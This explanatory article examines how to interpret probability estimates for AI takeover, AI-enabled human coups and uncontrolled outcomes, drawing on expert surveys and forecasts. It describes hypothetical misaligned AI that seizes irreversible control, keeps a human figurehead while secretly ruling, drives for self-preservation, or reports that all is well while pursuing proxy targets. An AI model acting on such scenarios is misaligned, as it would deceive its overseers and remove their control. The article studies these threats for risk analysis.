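# Probability estimates for AI takeover, human power grabs and outcomes no one controls

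## Three ways control could end up, and how to read a probability for each

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do much of the work that economies, governments and armies depend on. If it does, the goals that developers build into AI systems would become the main force shaping the future, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Since about 2021, researchers, forecasters and strategy organisations have published probabilities for several ways this could go badly. Some give separate estimates for AI systems seizing control and for people using AI to seize it, and a few also estimate the chance that nobody controls the future.

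These numbers are hard to compare. Two forecasters who expect exactly the same events can still publish different figures because they define the outcomes differently or have different dates in mind.

In an AI takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals gain control that humans cannot reverse. For example, the systems that run a country's factories, networks and weapons stop following instructions, and nobody can shut them down.

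In a human power grab, a person or small group uses AI to illegitimately seize power over a country or the world. For example, a president might replace soldiers with machines that obey only him and then cancel the election. When the target is a state, this is called an AI-enabled coup. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, covers this case.

In an uncontrolled outcome, competition or drift leads to a lasting bad result, and no person, group or AI system with unified aims holds control. For example, firms and ministries might each hand decisions to AI because their rivals have done so, until ordinary people have no leverage left as workers, taxpayers or voters, though nobody planned this. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes one such path.

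Philosophers draw much the same lines. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, begins with three scenarios: a group uses AI to disempower everyone else, the world grows too complex for humans to understand or shape, or AI systems actively seize power. The uncontrolled outcome is the hardest of these to picture because no single actor is to blame. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes systemic harm as coming from many agents and diffuse changes rather than from one agent or acute event. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, reach a similar view by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Humans can lose that ability through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

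AI takeover differs from a human power grab in whose goals the AI serves. An AI system is misaligned if it has goals that its developers or users did not intend. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes making AI systems behave as their designers intend from the broader problem of making AI's effect on the world good. Because the designers' intentions "might not be good", as Carlsmith notes, an aligned system can still do terrible things.

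Misalignment does not by itself amount to takeover. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), uses the term "bounded misalignment" for a model that misreads an instruction, or carries it out in a way its user would never have wanted, but does not covertly pursue a long-term aim of its own. He thinks such a model could still do extreme harm in high-stakes settings. That harm would not be an AI takeover unless the systems also gained lasting control for their own ends.

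### What two figures must have in common

Probability estimates are comparable only if they refer to the same event, and often they don't. AI takeover differs from human extinction, since people might survive under AI rule. Existential catastrophe is broader still. Bales uses the term to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and his examples, borrowed from the philosopher Toby Ord, include a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. A figure for "existential catastrophe from AI" may therefore include both AI takeover and the worst human power grabs.

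Definitions of rule by a few people vary just as much. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes one actor, or a handful, made so powerful by AI that most people have very little power of their own. The resulting order must also sustain itself, with nobody able to effectively challenge or undo it. The power may be economic or ideological as well as political or military, so a company that grew rich lawfully could meet the definition without seizing power. A junta that used AI to take a capital and fell five years later would not meet it, even though it had carried out a human power grab. The usual comparison between AI takeover and power grabs is therefore uneven, because AI takeover is irreversible by definition while a power grab can be temporary.

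Each probability depends on the period it covers. The probability by 2100 must be at least as high as the probability by 2040, because the longer period includes the shorter one. A constant risk of 1% a year would add up to about 10% over ten years and about 53% over 75. But the risk may change over time, so readers cannot convert a published figure to a different period unless they know how the forecaster spreads the risk across the years. Some estimates count from the arrival of powerful AI, so converting them to calendar dates also requires a forecast of when it will arrive.

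A probability may also depend on a condition. Barak guesses that if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) turns out badly, the result will be a "hot mess", with many contributing factors and no single cause. His guess concerns which kind of bad future is most likely, and leaves open whether a bad future is likely at all. Bales explicitly assumes in his scenario of interacting harms that no single actor decisively dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agents with boundless, insatiable aims appear. A probability for his scenario would apply only if those assumptions held. Comparing it with an ordinary forecast of AI takeover would be a mistake, because the assumptions exclude most of the futures in which AI takes over.

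Summarizing a group's forecasts as a single number adds a further problem. A few very high answers raise the mean but barely change the median. The medians for all the outcomes also may not sum to 100%, even when each person's answers do. Suppose three people each divide the future among AI takeover, a power grab and everything else. One gives 80%, 10% and 10%, the next gives 10%, 80% and 10%, and the last gives 10%, 10% and 80%. The median for every outcome is 10%, so the medians sum to 30%, while the means sum to 100%.

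Adding probabilities across outcomes makes sense only if the outcomes exclude one another. Barak sorts bad futures into five "families": catastrophic misuse, misalignment and loss of control, concentration of power among a few humans, a geopolitical shift toward authoritarian countries, and the hot mess. He says that they overlap, and he describes the hot mess as a combination of "none of the above" and "all of the above". The probabilities of his families could therefore add up to more than 100%, and subtracting the other four from the total probability of a bad outcome would not give the probability of the hot mess.

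### Converting a conditional figure

Forecasters often estimate the probability of a human power grab on the assumption that no AI takeover occurs. For example, team members at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, considered one kind of power grab, in which the chief executive of an AI company uses AI to become dictator. Their guesses ranged from 2% to 20%, assuming no AI takeover. A conditional figure like this cannot be used directly in a ratio with an unconditional probability of AI takeover.

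The conversion takes one line. Let m be the probability of AI takeover and g the probability of a power grab given no AI takeover. The worlds without AI takeover make up a share 1 − m of the total, and a power grab happens in a fraction g of them. Therefore:

unconditional probability of a power grab = (1 − m) × g

With invented numbers, if m is 30% and g is 10%, the unconditional probability of a power grab is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%. The takeover-to-power-grab ratio is then 30 to 7, about 4.3. Dividing 30 by 10 would give 3, making the two risks look closer than this forecaster believes they are. The error grows with m. Someone who agreed that g is 10% but put AI takeover at 80% would give a power grab an unconditional probability of 2%. Two people can therefore agree on how tempting and feasible a coup would be but publish very different figures for it, only because they disagree about misaligned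 AI.

The rule works for one person's figures, but it can't make the AI Futures Project's range unconditional, because the range does not show which probability of AI takeover goes with which guess. If everyone on the team put AI takeover at 30%, the range would become 1.4% to 14%. At 70%, it would be 0.6% to 6%.

Averaging answers before converting them can mislead in a similar way. Suppose one respondent puts m and g both at 10%, which gives 9%, and another puts m at 90% and g at 50%, which gives 5%. The average of their results is 7%. Averaging the inputs first gives 50% for m and 30% for g, and so a result of 15%, which is higher than either respondent's own figure. It is safer to convert each person's answers first and then average the results.

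The rule also assumes that no world contains both events. If a general used AI to seize a country in one decade and the AI displaced him in the next, both a power grab and an AI takeover would have happened. To count every power grab, including those followed by AI takeover, one would have to add m × h, where h is the probability of a power grab given that AI takeover also occurs. Forecasters who treat the outcomes as exclusive leave that term out and count each such world under only one outcome, and which one they choose can change their estimates a good deal.

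### A ruler who only seems to rule

Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in a comment under the 2025 post announcing Forethought's coup report that a successful AI-enabled coup would lower the remaining risk of AI takeover. He reasoned that the coup would end the AI race inside the country and would also suggest that alignment was working, because systems capable of taking over a country would have done so on someone's instructions and handed that person the power. An objector replied that misaligned systems that had found it convenient to use humans in taking over the United States might go on finding them useful for some time afterwards.

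Finnveden granted the point and said that it raised a question of definition. Suppose that after the coup the AI systems are almost guaranteed to end up in control, but for now they keep a human leader who believes he is in charge, because this is convenient for international politics. Finnveden's argument holds if this counts as an AI takeover, because a genuine human takeover still suggests that alignment worked. But if it counts as a human takeover, the argument fails, because an AI takeover remains likely to follow. He added that the label makes no practical difference to how much human takeover reduces the chance of AI takeover.

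By the definitions above, this case counts as AI takeover because the systems pursue their own goals and humans cannot reverse their control. A useful test is Bales's notion of "disenfranchisement", in which humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A ruler whose orders make no difference to those decisions does not preserve human influence. Real cases might be harder to classify because, as Chin and colleagues point out, control comes in levels. A figurehead could reliably get his palaces built and his rivals jailed while having no say over the direction of the economy or the army.

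Observers might never find out which case they were in. The AI Futures Project says that a chief executive who seizes power with loyal AI looks basically identical from the outside to one whom the AI exploits and later turns on. A forecasting question that depends on visible events would count both as human power grabs. That result would stand if the question's deadline passed before the AI turned on the executive.

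The invented forecaster with 30% on AI takeover and 7% on a power grab can illustrate the effect on published numbers. In this example, worlds with a figurehead make up 5 of the 30 percentage points.

| Label for the figurehead worlds | AI takeover | Human power grab | Power grab given no AI takeover | Takeover-to-power-grab ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 30% | 7% | 10% | 4.3 |
| Human power grab | 25% | 12% | 16% | 2.1 |

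The forecaster expects the same events in both rows, and the two outcomes total 37% in each. But the ratio halves from the first row to the second, and the conditional figure also changes, because the worlds "without AI takeover" now include the figurehead worlds.

### An obedient machine and an abhorrent regime

An AI system could do exactly what a murderous government wants, finding dissidents and running prisons without ever pursuing an aim of its own. If its designers intended this, they have succeeded in Carlsmith's sense. He assumes for working purposes that behaviour such as lying, stealing money or harming humans is generally unintended, but a regime of this kind is an exception. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, classes catastrophes that arise from human decisions rather than from autonomous AI as "misuse risks". This category includes more than human power grabs. For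 example, it covers people using an aligned AI to wage a war of extinction, which might leave no ruler.

Whether the regime counts as a human power grab depends on how its leaders came to power. It counts if they used AI to overthrow an elected government. If they had already ruled for thirty years and AI only made them impossible to remove, they seized no new power, and the case fits none of the three end states. A careful forecaster would put it in a residual "other" category, but a less careful one would count it as a power grab. Their published probabilities for power grabs would then differ even though they expected the regime to last equally long.

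Anyone who takes "aligned" to mean "good for humanity" will call the regime's AI misaligned, and may count the dictatorship as an AI takeover instead of a human power grab. The word "humanity" is also ambiguous. Bales counts even the dictatorial whims of a single human as human influence over civilisation, so a tyrant with obedient AI has not disenfranchised the species. Chin and colleagues hold that control is always relative to someone, which would leave the tyrant in control and his subjects without it. Two survey respondents who followed these accounts could expect the same dictatorship and give opposite answers when asked whether humans will lose control of the future.

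## Surveys of machine learning researchers

Some of the largest surveys of expert opinion on AI risk come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It surveyed published machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, using much the same questionnaire each time. Thousands of them have given a probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. None of the probability questions is specifically about a human power grab. One is specifically about loss of human control over AI, but in both 2022 and 2023 researchers gave that outcome a higher probability than the broader one that includes it.

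### Who answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey and compares it with the 2022 round. The journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers both rounds. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's leading conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and offered each respondent $50 after a pilot in which paid invitations drew more replies than unpaid ones.

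The latest round ran in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 were left after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The answers were 21 months old on publication and predate the models of 2025 and 2026.

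| Round | When it ran | Publication venues | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | June to August 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% |

With response rates this low, researchers who fear AI may have replied more often than the rest. Grace responds to this concern in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) on the survey's methods. She writes that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. She also found that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had a median estimate of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. That is good evidence that the result was not produced by respondents who were already deeply worried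 about AI.

The sample still doesn't represent the whole AI industry. Portfolio reports that the 2024 team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey.

### The extinction questions

AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about extinction. All three begin "What probability do you put on" and concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause they name and in whether they set a deadline:

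- The general question names "future AI advances" as the cause.
- The control question names "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The 100-year question repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years". AI Impacts introduced it in 2023.

Grace and colleagues give these results for the first two rounds:

| Question | Year | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
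| General | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 5% |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 10% |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Portfolio reports that answers to the general question in the 2024 round had a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%. Across all three wordings, 1,489 people answered, and the mean was 18.2%.

The median for the general question therefore doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion moved much less. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents change their minds. About 47% of respondents across the three wordings gave at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. This small rise moved the median to 10% because it took the share above half.

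The averages also hide wide disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared 241 language models' answers to the general question with human answers from 2023, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The models learned from human writing, which may well include reports of these surveys, so their figure of 10% is hardly independent of the human answers.

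### A part larger than the whole

The control question is narrower than the general one. If humanity goes extinct because people could not control advanced AI, then AI advances have caused human extinction. But people might also destroy themselves with AI systems that followed their instructions exactly, which would count only for the general question. The probability for the control question should therefore be no higher than the probability for the general question. Someone who gave 16% to the general question and 19% to the control question would be contradicting himself.

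Yet answers to the control question had the higher mean and median in both years. No respondent saw both questions, so the contradiction is between groups rather than within any one person's answers.

The wording probably affected people's answers, since the result came out the same way in both 2022 and 2023. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, but one group could still have contained more pessimists by chance. The published standard deviations allow a rough check. In 2023 the gap between the means was 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. If both wordings would have drawn the same mean from the whole population, a gap that large would turn up less than 1% of the time. The 2022 gap was larger, at 4.8 points, but it is weak evidence on its own because, with so few answers, its standard error was about 2.7 points.

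The outcome in the control question may have seemed more likely because the question describes how it would happen: people build something, lose control of it and suffer the consequences. With the general question, respondents have to think of scenarios themselves, and they may not think of that one, or may give it little weight among the more ordinary effects of "AI advances". Psychologists call the resulting mistake the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a detailed scenario more likely than a more general one that includes it.

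Some respondents may also have read the control question as conditional. "What probability do you put on human inability to control" AI causing extinction could mean "If humans can't control AI, how likely is extinction?" A person might reasonably answer 40% to that and 10% to the general question. Others may have blamed a failure of control on human negligence, and so left it out when they judged what "AI advances" would cause. AI Impacts' averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

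The problem also affects an argument that Grace makes in the FAQ in defence of the survey. She reasons that the median answer to a broad question must be at least as high as the median answer to a narrower one, so if the median researcher puts the risk within 100 years at 5%, the median for all time must be at least 5%. This is valid, but it also implies that a median of 10% on the control question should mean a median of at least 10% on the general question, and in 2022 and 2023 that median was 5%. Her modest conclusion that the median researcher puts the total risk at 5% or more still holds, but any more exact estimate depends on which wording one trusts.

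It isn't clear whether the pattern recurred in 2024. The two means that Portfolio reports imply that answers to the control and 100-year questions, taken together, also averaged about 18%. The mean could again have been higher for the control question than for the general one and lower for the 100-year question, or all three could have been about the same.

### Why subtraction fails

The risk from human misuse of AI can't be estimated by subtracting the control question's figures from the general question's. The general question covers every way in which AI could end or disempower humanity, and the control question covers loss of control, so the difference should be the probability of everything else, including the harm people do with AI that obeys them. But for the 2023 means, the difference is 16.2% minus 19.4%, or minus 3.2%. For the 2022 means it is minus 4.8%, and for the medians it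 is minus 5% in both years. A probability can't be negative, so these differences reflect how the questions were worded.

A positive remainder would have been more misleading, because people might have believed it. If the average answer to the control question had been 12%, someone would surely have published the remaining 4% as the chance of catastrophe through human misuse. But a wording effect of three or more percentage points could have produced most of that 4%, or made a true figure of 8% look like 4%.

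Subtracting one answer from the other would not isolate human power grabs, even if both were measured perfectly, because the remainder would also include wars and engineered plagues. It is also doubtful that power grabs belong in the total at all, since respondents may disagree about whether rule by a dictator with obedient AI is "disempowerment of the human species". Grace acknowledges that she doesn't know what respondents had in mind. AI Impacts widened the question beyond extinction to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity, and some respondents' written comments mentioned outcomes other than extinction. The 16% figure does not distinguish between people dying and people living without influence.

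The control question is ambiguous in the other direction because it does not require that an AI system gain control or pursue goals of its own. If humanity lost control of many competing systems and none of them ended up in charge, that would be an uncontrolled outcome rather than an AI takeover. So 19.4% is not an estimate of AI takeover either.

To get a usable split between the alternatives, researchers have to ask the same people about each one. They did this in a 2020 survey of AI safety researchers and in the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where participants rated 24 risks.

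### How far wording can move an answer

AI Impacts' surveys contain larger wording effects than this one. AI Impacts also asked every respondent about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It told them to assume that such machines will exist and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 respondents gave the worst outcome a mean probability of 9%.

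That is hard to reconcile with the 16.2% on the general extinction question. "Extremely bad" sounds at least as broad as extinction or similar disempowerment, and assuming that the machines will exist should, if anything, raise the risk. Here the same people answered both questions, so some of them must have given extinction or disempowerment a higher probability than extremely bad outcomes overall. The question format is a likely reason. People who have to divide 100 points among five boxes see the good outcomes next to the bad ones and give each some points, while people asked about a single disaster consider only that disaster. The format can't fully explain the gap, though, because in 2022 the two means were much closer, at 14% and 15.7%.

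Forecasters who divide 100% among takeover, power grabs and other outcomes may give lower figures than they would if asked about each separately, which matters when comparing splits.

Forecasts of timing varied even more with how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event. In 2023, the first group gave a 50% chance by 2047 and the second by 2116. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 round. Even on the tasks question alone, people who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

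The most extreme example comes from outside the series, in a study by Karger and colleagues (2023) that Grace and colleagues describe. The study asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. One version first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Answers to that version were almost a million times lower than answers to the other.

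If machine learning researchers reacted the same way, their 5% might represent a tiny probability. Grace doubts this. She points out that someone who thinks the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and that many respondents gave 10% or more, which would be a strange way to express a negligible chance. She also notes that researchers who had thought more about the subject, and had presumably come across other rare risks, gave similar or somewhat higher figures. These are reasonable arguments against very large distortions, but they don't rule out distortions of a few percentage points, which would be enough to make a subtraction unreliable.

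### Concern about authoritarian rulers

The 2023 survey included a question about people using AI for power, but AI Impacts didn't ask for a probability. It asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years: none, a little, substantial or extreme. For "authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population", 73% chose substantial or extreme concern, the same share as for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Only the shares for false information, at 86%, and the manipulation of public opinion, at 79%, were clearly higher.

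Two of the other scenarios resemble the remaining end states. In one, which is close to gradual disempowerment, automation leaves most people economically powerless; 47% of respondents rated this a substantial or extreme concern. In the other, AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce the human role in decisions. When Grace and colleagues ranked all eleven scenarios by concern, rule by authoritarians came third, economic powerlessness ninth and powerful AI with the wrong goals tenth.

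The ranking doesn't show that machine learning researchers think AI-backed tyranny is more likely than AI takeover. The 73% figure is the share of respondents who found the scenario worrying. If every respondent gave the scenario a 5% chance and found that worrying, the share would be 100%.

A respondent's level of concern also doesn't show what probability they had in mind. Grace and colleagues note that a scenario might concern people because it is especially likely, especially disastrous, or both, and that their results can't distinguish between these reasons. One researcher might be almost certain that governments will use AI to watch their citizens and consider this bad but survivable. Another might think there is a 2% chance that rogue AI will take over and that this would be the end of everything. Both might tick "extreme". A third might agree with the second about takeover but tick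 "a little" because 2% seems small to him. Concern ratings therefore can't be converted into probabilities, and the ratio between two ratings can't be used to estimate how likely an AI takeover is relative to a human power grab.

The scenario also describes a different event from a power grab, since a ruler who uses AI "to control their population" is already in power. A respondent could be sure it would happen and still think an AI-enabled coup very unlikely.

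AI Impacts did ask how likely AI systems are to pursue power themselves. Respondents rated how likely it was that some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, and "take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median rating below an even chance. This is not an estimate of takeover, since a system can try to gain power and fail. But it suggests why so many researchers rank loss of control to AI low among their worries while still giving extinction a probability well above zero.

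A more recent poll had similar results. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and most of them saw the main risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. But 30% also found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The poll is much weaker evidence than AI Impacts' ratings and adds little to them, because it had so few respondents and included no probabilities for the separate dangers.

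### Why researchers disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out why answers vary. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses (10%). Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn connections, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship he belonged to. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

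In the main part of Field's survey, respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, rather than giving probabilities. They then read a short text about AI and rated the statements again. Before the reading, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. If everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both.

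The answers fell into two clusters. People who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that humans could always switch off a misbehaving system and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People in the other cluster, who held the "uncontrollable agent" view, expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. They also knew more AI safety terms. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that staying switched on and gathering resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals.

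Field suggests that this unfamiliarity explains much of the scepticism. That may be true, but people who find the danger implausible also have little reason to read about it, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which came first. His comparisons between professions are even less reliable, because the average ratings he gives for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

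None of the nine statements mentions misuse by people or companies. Field did give one group of respondents a *WIRED* article about blocking the malicious use of AI, but he chose it as the neutral text because it didn't mention artificial general intelligence or existential risk. He then measured the effect of three more alarming texts against it. He therefore treated misuse as background to the dispute, and his clusters provide little evidence of how his respondents would have judged a human power grab.

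This gap matters most for respondents who see AI as a tool. They have good reason to give AI takeover a low probability, because they expect AI to do what its owner wants. But obedient AI also makes a coup easier, so they could consistently put the risk from a president or a chief executive well above the risk from AI itself. They could also think both risks are tiny. Those who agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated were working through a list that also covered off switches and machines with their own goals, and they may not have been thinking about dictators at all.

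## Expert panels that rated several AI risks side by side

Two studies asked experts about both misaligned AI and human abuse of AI in the same questionnaire. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed AI safety and governance researchers in 2020, and a team from MIT and the University of Queensland asked a larger panel about 24 risks in 2025. In both studies, experts rated the option closest to a human power grab about the same as each option for misaligned AI. But neither questionnaire asked specifically about power grabs, and how the researchers defined their categories may explain much of the similarity.

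### Dividing up a catastrophe

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent their survey to 135 researchers in August 2020 and published a summary in June 2021. The researchers were at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, though some worked independently. Of the 135, 75 replied, a response rate of 56%, compared with 15% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of machine learning researchers.

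The respondents had all chosen to work on AI safety or governance, so the high response rate doesn't make the group neutral. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the median respondent put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at about 10% overall and about 5% in the next 50 years. The estimate rose to about 25% assuming nobody made a directed effort to prevent one. Individual answers ran from 0.1% to 100%.

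In the main question, respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide 100% among five scenarios and an "other" option. Clarke and his colleagues asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so the average for each scenario may come from a slightly different group.

Their very broad definition of the catastrophe covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This included futures in which people survive but use AI so badly that they fall permanently and drastically short of their potential. After publication, a reader pointed out that the definition seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built one. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases, but weren't sure that respondents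 had understood this.

The "superintelligence" scenario takes its name from a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The next two scenarios in the table come from *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

| Scenario | What happens | Closest end state |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | AI takeover |
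| Influence-seeking AI | Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and humans go extinct or permanently lose all influence | AI takeover |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue measurable targets instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence | Uncontrolled outcome |
| War | Humans fight a war that AI has made worse, and their deliberate actions cause the catastrophe | Depends on who, if anyone, rules afterwards |
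| Misuse | One or more people or groups intentionally misuse AI, outside a war that AI brought about | Human power grab, in some cases |

The five named scenarios had similar medians, between 10% and 12.5%, and similar means, between 15% and 18%. For "other", the median was 20% and the mean was 25%.

Individual respondents favored some scenarios much more strongly than these averages suggest. Almost two-thirds gave 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios, yet every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. On superintelligence, a quarter of respondents answered 5% or less and another quarter answered 20% or more. Answers differed from the mean by an average of 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on which of the six options was being rated. If respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option, that average would have been about 28 points.

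The respondents also had little confidence in their answers. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

Answers depended somewhat on respondents' jobs. Astral Codex Ten reports that people in government and policy work worried more about war and misuse, while technical researchers worried more about failing to control what AI systems optimise for. Judging from the graphs, Alexander puts the difference at roughly 10% versus 15%. The overall averages therefore depend partly on how many people from each group Clarke and his colleagues invited.

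### Half the probability, but not all of it for takeover

The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios of misaligned AI: superintelligence, influence-seeking AI and easy-to-measure goals. This is higher than the sum of the three separate medians, because medians need not add up. The result does not show that AI takeover accounts for half the danger.

Nobody seizes power in the scenario of easy-to-measure goals. Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with a robot police officer that is told to reduce the crime rate and does so by making crimes harder to report. Similar systems spread through society and keep reporting that all is well while society falls apart. The survey's definition excludes cases in which either of the other two scenarios also occurs, so it describes drift without a takeover, which is an uncontrolled outcome. The means for all three scenarios were similar,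 so roughly a third of the probability that respondents gave to misaligned AI belongs to drift.

"Misuse" is just as loose a measure of human power grabs. Alexander gives three examples: terrorists destroy the world with weapons that AI helped them invent, a dictatorship uses AI to crush dissent and entrench itself forever, or billionaires use AI to get so rich that they become a permanent oligarchy. None of these is clearly a power grab. The terrorists don't end up ruling anyone, the dictators are already in power, and the billionaires may not have broken any law. A general who used AI to overthrow an elected government and rule forever would also count as misuse, but we can't tell from the survey how much of the misuse probability respondents gave to coups like this.

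Some power grabs also fall outside the misuse category. If a country's leader started a war because AI had given him an advantage, and then used AI to conquer the world, the catastrophe would count as war. A coup that led to ten years of dictatorship wouldn't be counted at all, because it would not be an existential catastrophe. Other coups may be counted under "other". Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind for that category, and according to Clarke and his colleagues, most of those scenarios had never been written up publicly.

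Alexander was surprised that war and misuse didn't rank higher. He reasoned that even if the theories about superintelligence are entirely correct, people could use AI to destroy the world before anyone builds a superintelligence. That is a good reason to expect misuse first, but respondents were judging only catastrophes that end or permanently ruin humanity's future. They may have expected plenty of misuse but thought it would rarely lead to terrorists killing everyone or a dictator ruling forever.

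### How the list of options affects the ratio

The means for the two takeover scenarios add up to 30% to 36%, about twice the 15% to 18% for misuse. However, this may be largely because the survey had two options for takeover and only one for misuse. If the six options had equal shares, each would get 16.7%, and the means for the five named scenarios are all within two points of that. Psychologists have found that people who divide probability among a list of categories tend towards equal shares, an effect known as partition dependence. If the survey had offered one option for takeover and separate options for terrorism, coups and entrenched dictatorships, misuse might have had a higher total than takeover.

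Partition dependence can't be the whole explanation, because most respondents gave the options very unequal points. But there is no way to tell how much of the two-to-one ratio would remain if the list were different.

Clarke and his colleagues listed the scenarios that had been most prominent in earlier discussions, and they noted that nearly all the alternatives to superintelligence had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Of their respondents, 69% said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. The researchers suggested that these people might have come to think that something else would happen first. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, people can lower their estimate for superintelligence to make room for a new scenario, even if they find the argument for superintelligence as strong as before.

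All these shares are also conditional on a catastrophe having happened. Multiplying them by the median respondent's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, about 10%, gives unconditional probabilities of about 5% for the three misaligned-AI scenarios together and a little under 2% for misuse. Both figures are rough because they come from group averages rather than from each person's answers.

Alexander's post in Astral Codex Ten first gives 10% as the probability of any AI-related catastrophe, but its conclusions give the same figure as the probability that unaligned AI will cause human extinction. The first category also includes wars, misuse and futures in which people survive, so these researchers' estimate for extinction through unaligned AI must have been lower.

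### The 2025 Delphi panel

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This is meant to clear up misunderstandings without letting the most senior or confident people sway the rest. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and the results came out in June 2026. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. University researchers were the largest group, and only nine participants said they worked at leading AI companies.

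For each risk, the panel's experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they thought the harm would be by September 2030. They did not have to assume that a catastrophe had happened. They rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

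These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for five of the risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

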